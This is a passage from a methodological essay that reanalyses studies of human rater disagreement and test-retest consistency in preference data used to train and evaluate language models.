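Some of the missing information can come only from the user, not the developer. For example, the answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o classify 3,580 requests from five sets used to evaluate language models. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some requests in more than one category.

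The team then wrote the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" with the answer "Yes." They tested three pairs of similarly ranked models on 100 requests each, and three people judged each comparison. The agreement figure is the average share of judgments that match the majority.

| Models compared | No context | Raters see the context | Raters and models see the context |
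|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

The middle column is the better test because in it the raters judged the same responses as in the first column and only the context was new. Agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, but no increase was statistically significant. The responses also changed in the last column, where only the rise of nearly 9 points for Claude and Llama was significant. All the rates are low for this measure, since three people picking at random among A, B and a tie would score 63%, and more if they picked ties less often.

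Context changed some verdicts. Raters preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% when neither they nor the models had context, but preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33% when both did. For Claude and Llama, giving raters context raised the share of ties from 4% to 18%, even though the responses were the same. Some of the original preferences therefore depended on assumptions about the user, and disappeared when Malaviya and colleagues supplied the missing context.

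One reply to the objection is that detailed guidelines can raise agreement by replacing the raters' preferences with those of whoever wrote the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation and recommend it when a developer wants a model to apply one policy consistently. A company that moderates content needs that consistency, and written guidelines let outsiders see and challenge the policy. But the 93.7% then measures how consistently people can apply the rules and isn't evidence that they share a view of what is hateful.

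*Safe RLHF* had raters compare responses on helpfulness and safety separately. A rater who gives one overall preference has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. With separate questions, the developer makes that decision during training. Raters agreed more this way, partly because they no longer had to make a judgment on which people differ.

Neither result shows how much of the original disagreement was error. Guidelines can raise agreement both by preventing misreadings and by suppressing raters' tastes. A developer who wants to know what users prefer should therefore be careful about using agreement to choose between two sets of instructions.

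### What the view predicts for repeat judgments

This view's strongest prediction is that raters agree with themselves much more often than with each other. In the college example, two random students agree on 79% of comparisons on average, but each student would make the same choice every time they saw the same comparison.

Suppose disagreement came only from random error, so that all raters had the same chance of picking the better response on a given pair and made independent errors each time. Raters would then agree with their own earlier judgments no more often than with each other's. If they agreed with each other 73% of the time, they would also repeat their own choices 73% of the time. If lasting differences between people caused all the disagreement, raters would repeat their own choices close to 100% of the time.

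Adding raters can't replace this test. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that with three labels per post, a 2–1 split may come from a real difference in where people draw the line or from one person's misreading. A larger group would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

High test-retest agreement would not by itself show that raters differ in taste. People may remember their first answer, and a rater who always picks the longer response without reading either would be perfectly consistent. Differences that come from the request should also be less stable than differences in taste, because the same person can interpret an ambiguous prompt differently on different days.

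The prediction also assumes that each rater has a preference between the responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates three assumptions behind RLHF: people have preferences between responses, the comparison task captures them, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. Research on real differences between raters has challenged the third. If the first is false, a rater can choose differently on another day without making a mistake or changing their taste.

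## The view that judgments are formed at the moment of asking

On this view, many raters have no preference between two responses until they are asked for one. Someone who compares two explanations of a tax rule, for example, has usually read neither before and may not care which is better, but still has to choose. When asked, raters form a preference from whatever stands out at that moment, such as the wording of the question or a response's length, formatting or side of the screen, so they could have chosen differently if the comparison had been presented another way.

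The error view assumes that all raters are trying to judge the same quality, and the view based on real differences assumes that each rater already has a preference. If neither exists for a rater, more careful measurement cannot find it.

### Roots in psychology

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, trace the idea back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. Many seemed to answer almost at random. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when someone without an opinion gives one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

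In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people who preferred one of two gambles in a direct choice often put a higher price on the other, so the ranking depended on whether they chose or set prices. In a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argued that people build a ranking of options when asked, using the considerations that seem relevant, rather than carrying a complete one in their heads.

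People are also poor at reporting what influenced them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The effect is weaker for moral attitudes, where people noticed a third to a half of the swaps.

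A preference built on the spot can look like the fluctuating judgments of Thurstone's observer. A rater who would choose response A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be defensible. They object to treating choices the same way when the rater has no underlying preference, or when the choice follows something a model shouldn't learn from, such as the order of the responses.

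### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a range from no signal to a strong one, and recommend a different treatment for each kind:

| Kind of answer | How it arises | Typical sign | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Large swings on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude or give less weight |
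| Constructed preference | The rater builds a preference from what stands out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or isn't reading | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater applies their own values or tastes | Stable answers over time and across wordings | Train on it and represent differences between people |

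They expect stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and trouble when the request is value-laden or ambiguous or the exchange is too trivial for anyone to care about. They don't claim that most comparisons produce non-attitudes.

Repeating a question may not reveal that raters understand it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If each gives the same answer every time, their disagreement could look like a difference in taste. Detecting the different interpretations requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters.

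### How often similar items got different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how common inconsistency is by looking for cases in which one person had scored two similar items. They used two datasets that contain scores rather than pairwise comparisons.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collects ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries who talked with language models about topics of their choice. They rated each reply with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the site recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 that they did not see. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

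The team used a language model that turns text into numerical vectors to find the similar prompts. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between scores from the same rater.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required (identical text = 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
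| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of such pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM column seems to mix two counts. If four fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average about 60 points for the overall average to be 23.7. In a robustness check in the same paper, 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs were at least 15 points apart, which fits the median rater's 56.4% much better.

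The larger count probably consists mostly of different replies to the same prompt. PRISM participants saw up to four models' replies to their opening message. Four replies make six pairs, so the opening messages of 8,011 conversations could alone yield about 48,000 pairs. A participant who scores one of these replies 80 and another 50 is showing a preference rather than being inconsistent.

The smaller count has the same weakness. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 70 had identical prompts but different replies. Only 44 had the same prompt, reply and model. The scores in those pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

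Ghafouri and colleagues treat these 44 cases as repeat judgments made at different times, but some probably came from a single screen. After the opening message, PRISM showed two replies from the same model at each turn, and a model can produce the same text twice. In one of the 44 cases, the participant thanks the model for its advice and the reply mentions investing. It is unlikely that someone sent that message in two separate conversations and got the same reply. When identical replies on one screen received different scores, the cause may be careless use of the slider, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge adds noise to each person's scores.

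The 44 cases also don't show how often raters are inconsistent, because the team selected them for having large gaps and left out identical replies that received similar scores. The team classified 57% of the 44 as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and one case as a genuine but unsettled preference. It classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which was close to automatic because the classification depended on whether the researchers could imagine a plausible preference about the content.

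### Whether similar items should get equal scores

Two prompts can have almost the same wording but differ in the one detail that matters. Two similar prompts in PluriHarms concern how strangers gain children's trust online and differ mainly in the children's ages, under 12 in one and 14 to 16 in the other. A rater may reasonably find one more harmful.

The design of PluriHarms makes such differences likely. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Two very similar prompts in the final set may therefore be versions meant to differ in harm. People's average scores rose with the intended level of harm (rank correlation 0.59).

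Only seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity test, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these were not equivalent. For those four, one researcher decided which prompt should score higher. The next table separates them from the other three.

| | Three equivalent pairs | Four non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 281 | 392 |
| Scores within 15 points | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| Gap above 15 points in the expected direction | – | 27.0% |
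| Gap above 15 points in the opposite direction | – | 7.9% |
| Gap of 16 to 30 points | 12.5% | – |
| Gap above 30 points | 16.7% | – |

These percentages imply 219 gaps of more than 15 points. In 106 of them, almost half, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers had judged more harmful. The 35.7% in the earlier table includes these 106 gaps as inconsistencies, even though the raters were making the distinction the researchers expected.

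The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. On the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, because nearly everyone scored both prompts close to zero. That share was 22% for the pair asking how to find weaknesses in an app and 24% for the pair asking how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

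Averaging over raters nearly removed the difference between the app prompts, which scored 48.2 and 49.3, because individual swings cancelled out. A large difference remained between the reactor prompts. The one that mentioned "ignoring alarms" averaged 79.6, and the one about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" averaged 64.7. If the two requests are equivalent, many raters reacted to the wording in the same direction, and adding raters would only measure this shift more precisely. But a reader could also think that the first request, which asks for a rapid increase in reactivity, is more dangerous.

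A rater who scores a response at 85 one day and 65 the next may still prefer it to a weak alternative on both days. The two datasets are therefore better evidence that people use scales inconsistently than that they reverse their choices.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects group verdicts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept themes in which a rater had scored at least five prompts. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores within the theme are no more alike than scores picked at random.

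Raters in the less consistent half scored prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

A simulation in an appendix drew five raters at a time and labeled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Removing the inconsistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and removing the consistent half instead changed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two results, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

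The ratio also may not measure unstable preferences, because it doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same item. A rater who gives 20 to a mild request about animals and 90 to a graphic one gets a higher ratio than someone who gives both 80. The higher ratio can come from reading closely, particularly in a dataset whose prompts differ in harm by design. On average, raters' ratios were well below 1, so raters generally judged prompts on the same theme more alike than chance would predict.

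The changed labels may instead reflect how strict the remaining raters are. If the less consistent half is also more lenient, removing it will raise the scores, whatever the reason for the leniency. The dataset was sensitive to this because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of prompts to fall in the middle of the harm range, where a small change in score can change a prompt's label. Developers also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

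### The swap experiment

Wu applied Johansson's method to response comparisons. He recruited 50 people on Prolific, and each judged 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's data. After some choices, he showed participants one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to write down their reason. In four of the 20 comparisons, this was the response they had not chosen. It had no A or B label, and participants could no longer see the two responses side by side.

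Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials and did not object in the other 182 (91.0%, 95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because each of the 50 participants contributed four trials and 39 missed the swap in all four.

Wu then used several language models to classify each written reason by the response it described, and reviewed the first round by hand.

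| What the written reason matched | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response shown after the swap | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither (for example, "Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases, the participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

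The 91% therefore overstates how many people lost track of their choice. In more than a third of the trials, participants did not object but gave reasons that fit the response they had originally picked. Excluding trials with vague reasons, 87 of the remaining 129 (67%) show some trace of the original choice. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not objected to any of them.

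### Why an unnoticed swap is not a reversed label

Participants made their choices before the swap, and Wu never asked them to choose again. The swap changed only the page that asked for a reason, so the labels that would go into a training set stayed the same. The experiment measures whether people notice and report that a page misstates their choice, not how often they would choose differently if they saw the same pair again.

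A person could have a stable preference and still miss the swap. The responses were short and unfamiliar, and participants had no reason to suspect that the page was wrong. Someone who reads quickly, picks the clearer answer and forgets the details would make the same choice a week later if clarity always matters to them. Others may have noticed a mistake but not disputed it because they were being paid to finish the task.

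The results suggest that many participants were not strongly committed to their choices, since a rater with a firm view of two responses would more often object when the wrong one was presented as their choice. But weak commitment is consistent with all three views. On the error view, for example, we would expect it when two responses are about equally good.

Participants' choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time. That is below the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, and Wu takes it as a sign that many labels are unstable. But agreement between different people can't show that anyone's choice was unstable. Wu's participants also chose the "better" response, while Anthropic's labels mark the more helpful or more harmful one. Selecting short responses may have lowered agreement too, if it left out pairs that differed greatly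 in length or detail.

### Wu's case that it still matters

Wu argues that telling people they made a choice can change their later preferences. In earlier studies, people whose choice of face had been swapped tended to favour the substituted face afterwards, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. If raters work through a long conversation in which each chosen response becomes part of the next turn, as Anthropic's raters did, a wrong click could affect their later choices. Wu did not test for effects on later comparisons.

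Some projects ask raters to explain their choices, partly to make sure they read the responses. But Wu's participants wrote reasons for responses they hadn't chosen that were as long as their reasons for real choices and took as long to write. A careful-looking explanation therefore doesn't show that the recorded choice is the one the rater made. For the same reason, a developer can't count on raters to report a software fault that attaches their choice to the wrong response.

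Wu argues most forcefully that nobody would notice bad labels. In a separate experiment he swapped labels on purpose, and the reward models' accuracy fell much more slowly than the gaps between their scores. This matters if a large share of real labels are unstable, but the human experiment can't show how many are. Wu lists repeat judgments for future research.

### What the view predicts

If raters build their preferences from what they see on the screen, they should reverse them more often when the screen changes than when it stays the same. Under simple random error, the rate of reversal wouldn't depend on the layout.

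For example, suppose a rater has no preference between two responses and chooses the one on the left with probability p, independently each time. The rater picks the same response twice with probability p² + (1 − p)² if the order stays the same and 2p(1 − p) if it is reversed.

| Chance of choosing the left response | Same response again, same order | Same response again, order reversed | Majority of three picks the left response |
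|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 48% | 65% |
| 80% | 68% | 32% | 90% |

A rater who picks the better response 80% of the time, with independent errors, would repeat 68% of choices when shown the same pairs again, whether the responses appear in the same order or reversed. A rater with a firm preference would repeat nearly all choices in both cases.

The last column shows why pooling may not help here. Pooling reduces independent errors, but when raters share a bias toward the left, a larger group is more likely to choose whatever is on the left. Randomising the order for each rater removes this bias from the group's verdict, although the individual choices still contain no information about quality. A preference for long or heavily formatted responses is harder to remove, because length and formatting are part of the responses themselves.

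Whether people read or hear a response can also shift everyone's scores in the same direction. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters judged replies from PRISM. The average score from those who read the replies differed from the original participants' average by only 0.4 points, while those who heard them gave scores 7.3 points higher. The close match between readers would be surprising if judgments were formed wholly at the moment of asking, though an average can stay the same while individual scores change. The effect of audio fits that view better. But a rise that applied equally to both responses would cancel out in a pairwise comparison, so the 7.3 points don't show that anyone's choice would change.

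Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tested preferences more directly and, according to Wu, found that simple changes in wording or display can shift them. Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed only 15 people and found a statistically significant difference for just one of two pairs of equivalent prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking for unstable choices by showing each rater 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. At 50 cents a judgment, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments would cost only $250. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that raters without a preference don't have to invent one.

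A good test of this view would repeat some pairs unchanged and others with the responses in reverse order or the question reworded. Repeating every pair unchanged would miss part of what the view predicts, because the same cues could produce the same choice again. Lower agreement on the altered pairs than on the unchanged ones would be evidence that the presentation helped form the choice.

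## How often the same rater reverses a judgment

Each of the three views of disagreement predicts a different gap between how often raters repeat their own choices and how often they agree with each other. This gap has an exact meaning when the same raters judge the same pairs.

### What the gap between the two rates measures

For one pair of responses, A and B, let p be the probability that a given rater chooses A. The arithmetic is simpler with x = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a rater who always chooses A, −1 for one who always chooses B, and 0 for one who flips a coin. A rater who judges the pair twice gives the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + x²)/2. Two raters with values x₁ and x₂ give the same answer with probability (1 + x₁x₂)/2. Averaging over a large group of raters gives

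test-retest agreement = (1 + mean of x²)/2

agreement between raters = (1 + square of mean x)/2

The gap between the two rates is half the variance of x across raters, because the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The gap is never negative. It is zero if every rater has the same probability of choosing A, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. For a dataset with many pairs, both rates are averages over the pairs.

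The table shows three invented groups judging one pair. In each group, two raters agree 73% of the time.

| Group | Probability of choosing A | Agreement between raters | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 84% for everyone | 73% | 73% |
| Error and some differences in taste | 90% for 92% of raters, 10% for the rest | 73% | 82% |
| Differences in taste only | 100% for 84% of raters, 0% for the rest | 73% | 100% |

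The formulas assume that a rater's two judgments are independent and that nothing relevant changes between them, either in the rater or on the screen. The order in which responses appear can also create a false gap between how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. Suppose no rater has any preference, but everyone chooses the response on the left 80% of the time. If the software picks a random order for each rater and keeps that order for the repeat, raters repeat 68% of their choices but agree with each other only 50% of the time. The 18-point gap would look like a difference in taste. Reversing the order on half of the repeats removes the gap by lowering self-agreement to 50%.

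### Repeated comparisons after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a direct test of this on language model responses. The main study tested whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it knows about them. Participants built a profile from their own ChatGPT history, and the researchers took real questions from that history. For each question, one of three commercial models wrote two responses, one with access to nine facts about the participant and one without. Participants rated which response they would rather receive on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

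Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same questions and responses again, without seeing their earlier choices. The table gives the share of pairs on which they preferred the same response both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
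|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The true intervals are wider because all 75 repeats came from only ten people, and one unusually careless or careful person could move the result by several points. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

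If participants were equally firm on every pair, making the same choice twice 68% of the time would mean they had an 80% chance of picking the response they favoured each time they saw the pair. The same calculation gives 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

Some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. By the paper's definition, a repeat matches only if the participant preferred the same response twice, so choosing "about the same" on the second showing is a mismatch. The paper does not report how many mismatches were ties. In the main study, 18% of judgments (148 of 821) were ties. At that rate, 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches would be ties, and participants would have repeated about 83% of the choices in which they picked one of the two responses both times. Participants therefore reversed their judgment on at most 32% of the pairs, and perhaps on half as many.

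The choice of pairs also affected the result. Participants had initially stated a definite preference on all 75, which excludes pairs they found too close to call and probably raises the rate. A language model had also screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 whose responses differed most because of the personal facts. The effect of this screening is harder to predict, because a response full of personal references is easy to tell apart from a general one, but a person may still find it hard to choose between them.

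Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so nobody else judged the same pairs and the study cannot show how much more often raters agree with themselves than with each other. Using another project's figure for agreement between raters does not work. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other 72% to 73% of the time, which is more often than these participants agreed with themselves. That is impossible when the same raters judge the same pairs under stable conditions, so the mismatch must come from chance, the rules for ties or the difference between the pairs.

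The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, because participants had repeated their slight ones so unreliably. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the 291 strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the test-retest rate of 73.9%. An ideal model could exceed that rate, because it would always name the response that the participant is more likely to choose, whereas a repeat judgment contains random error. The ideal model would be right about 74% of the time if participants were certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest, and about 85% of the time if they were equally consistent on every pair. The reward model could therefore have up to 12 points left to gain.

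### People who came back after 22 months

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants from the PRISM study, which had collected their ratings of language model replies in late 2023. In September 2025, these participants talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the second was trained on the pooled PRISM ratings, the third was trained on the same ratings with a learned code for each participant, and the fourth received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

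Each participant had a set of four conversations on each of four subjects. After each set, they ranked the models and also rated each one from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with the 68.0% from the memory study, because participants chose among four options, where guessing would match 25% of the time. The equivalent rate for a choice between two options is about 79%.

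The 68.8% measures whether two ways of asking about the same conversations, within a few minutes of each other, give the same answer. Participants could remember their first answer when they gave the second, which should raise the figure. But a slider and a ranking are different tasks, and two models with nearly equal ratings can easily swap places, which should lower it. The figure is only modest evidence that the question helps to form the answer, because careless use of the slider would also lower it.

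Other ways of asking matched no better. Participants would pay the most for their highest-rated model in 72.3% of cases. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite in only 30% to 39% of cases. People may write more to a model for reasons other than liking it, such as correcting its mistakes.

Position on the screen had a small effect. The researchers placed the models in random order, so if position had no effect, each position would have held the favourite about 25% of the time. The last position held it 28.6% of the time, and the other three between 23.2% and 24.1%. A bias of this size could reverse some close choices but few clear ones.

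The study also measured whether people's general wishes had changed. In 2023, participants had written a few sentences about how they wanted an AI model to behave. When they were shown their own words again, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

But agreeing with one's own earlier statement is easier than writing the same statement again. In Wu's swap experiment, people let most false claims about their own choices pass without objection, so some of the 92% may reflect politeness or inattention. Participants could also edit the text, and 46.8% did, changing 121 characters on average. That is about one sentence in a statement of two to five sentences, though Kirk and colleagues call these edits small. A person whose broad preferences stay the same, such as always wanting "accurate and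 concise" answers, may also still judge the same pair differently on two days.

The test most relevant to lasting differences between people is whether training on someone's own ratings helped. The table gives two of the results.

| Model | Chosen as favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a code for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
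| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the gain in ratings, and the individual codes added only 1.5 points out of 100. After the full conversations, participants did not rank either trained model first significantly more often than the other. Choosing between the two models' first replies, participants would choose the one from the model with individual codes about 53% of the time.

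The small gain may mean that people mostly want the same things. Both trained models wrote longer first replies than the other two, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being chosen by 1.57. Alternatively, the method may have learned little about each person, because the PRISM data contain about 46 ratings per participant and these were nearly two years old. The pooled model could also have picked up some individual tastes indirectly, because people who ask about the same subjects may like similar answers. The individual codes still had a significant advantage over the unmodified model after the team adjusted for length. The small gain is therefore evidence against large, easily learned differences in taste, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the variance of x.

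None of these results comes from repeating an identical comparison. Participants saw new replies from new models, so a change in choice between 2023 and 2025 would not have been a reversal.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the same comparisons many more times, but people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and their record of violent crime. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so each person judged each one six to ten times.

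On average, people departed from their own most frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The test-retest reversal rate, how often someone gives different answers on two showings, is higher. It is about 11% for someone who gives their usual answer 94% of the time, and 32% for someone who gives it 80% of the time. Measuring departures from the most frequent answer also makes people who guess look more consistent than they are. Someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their most frequent answer only about 34% of the time over six showings, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance.

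On the hardest comparisons, people choosing between patients made the same choice again about as often as the ten participants in the memory study did when choosing between responses. These rates are only loosely comparable because the kidney choices had no tie option.

Answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient. People were less consistent if they weighed more of the facts, and somewhat less consistent if they took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link with difficulty does not support that conclusion, because Thurstone's model, in which all disagreement is random error, also predicts more reversals when two options are nearly equal.

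Another result from the study is better evidence of lasting differences. Small models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices more accurately than a language model trained on everyone's choices. This is the opposite of the small gain in *PRISM-X*. The comparison is imperfect because the individual and pooled models used different methods. Individual tastes may be much easier to learn from 180 to 300 choices per person, with only eight facts to weigh, than from 46 ratings of free text.

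### Studies that measured both rates

Three studies measured both self-agreement and agreement between people on the same material, so the two can be compared. None of them had raters judge which of two responses was better.

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people look for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in dialogues written by AI. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. Five people labelled each dialogue: a teenager, a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, treating two people's answers as further apart the less their lists of techniques overlapped.

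| Annotators | Between people, first round | Between people, second round | With oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Others | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |
| All | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |

People agreed with themselves more than with each other, as expected if some of their differences last. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they fell 0.56 short of agreeing with themselves and about 0.68 short of agreeing with each other. By this measure, about four fifths of the disagreement between people also appeared when one person labelled the same dialogue twice, and only the remaining fifth was due to lasting differences between people.

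The split is approximate because alpha compares disagreement with what chance would produce, and the researchers calculated that separately for each person's own labels. Someone who favours a few labels would often agree with themselves by chance, which lowers their alpha and hides part of any lasting difference between people. Choosing several labels from a list of 20 is also harder than picking one of two responses, so the proportions may differ for response comparisons.

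Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate how similar two responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators rated overall similarity first, then similarity of meaning and of form a day later. In each round, each annotator saw three pairs twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time and at least 12 other items in between, which gave 24 repeats for each question.

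| Question | Same rating on the repeat | Repeat within one point | Two annotators within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% |

No annotator's rating moved by more than one point on a repeat, but two annotators differed by more than that on 16% to 22% of the pairs they shared. With only 24 repeats, the true rate at which one annotator stays within a point could be as low as 86%, so the gap between agreement with oneself and agreement with others may be small for form. The repeats also came within one sitting, so annotators could remember their first rating. They therefore test how steadily people use a scale over half an hour or so, and are only a weak test of whether their views would last.

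In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, and each unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time. On a later set of 313 uses, one of them gave all ten hidden repeats the same label both times. Ten repeats are too few to estimate how often a rater reverses a judgment, and chance alone produces many matches when one label is rare. Annotators found about one in ten recent uses annoying, and someone who applied that label to a random tenth of the items each time would match their earlier label 82% of the time. The two researchers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Their tastes may differ, but with so few repeats, the labels could also reflect passing reactions.

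Machine translation researchers faced the same problem earlier. In the late 2000s, the annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation began giving annotators some ranking tasks twice and reporting how often they agreed with themselves as well as with each other. Self-agreement was usually higher, but far from perfect.

### Memory and changed standards

Raters who remember their earlier choices can repeat them, which raises test-retest agreement. If participants in the memory study had recognised a fifth of the pairs and repeated their earlier choices, they would have needed to match on only 60% of the others to reach 68% overall. They were judging answers to their own past questions, which may be easier to remember than a stranger's. Keswani and colleagues tried to prevent recall by changing the order of the facts and the side of the screen on every showing. This makes recall harder,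 but the layout changes may also affect judgments, so they could account for part of the instability the study found.

Test-retest agreement falls when a rater's standards change. Suppose a rater chooses response A 90% of the time at first and 70% of the time after a week of comparisons. Their first-day and last-day answers will match 66% of the time, whereas two answers given on the first day would match 82% of the time. A developer who saw only the 66% figure might conclude that the rater was careless from the start.

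Markiewicz and colleagues found signs that annotators' standards do change. Annotators were more certain of their answers in the second round (3.92 against 3.67 on a five-point scale) and took less time. They kept 75% of their "door-in-the-face" labels (making an excessive request so that a smaller one seems reasonable) but only 41% of their "liking" labels. Their most common change was from "liking" to the more specific "labeling". Random slips would be unlikely to move labels so consistently in one direction.

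The researchers interpret this as growing competence. In their test, a language model given 30 examples from the second round matched the annotators' labels on other dialogues slightly better than one given examples from the first round, with an overlap of 0.536 against 0.521. This is weak support, because the annotators had labelled those other dialogues after the first round, when their standards may already have begun to shift. If so, the better match would show that their standards had changed but not that they had improved. Learning also can't explain all of the inconsistency, because the people without expert training changed their labels more than the experts did, yet their agreement with each other did not rise.

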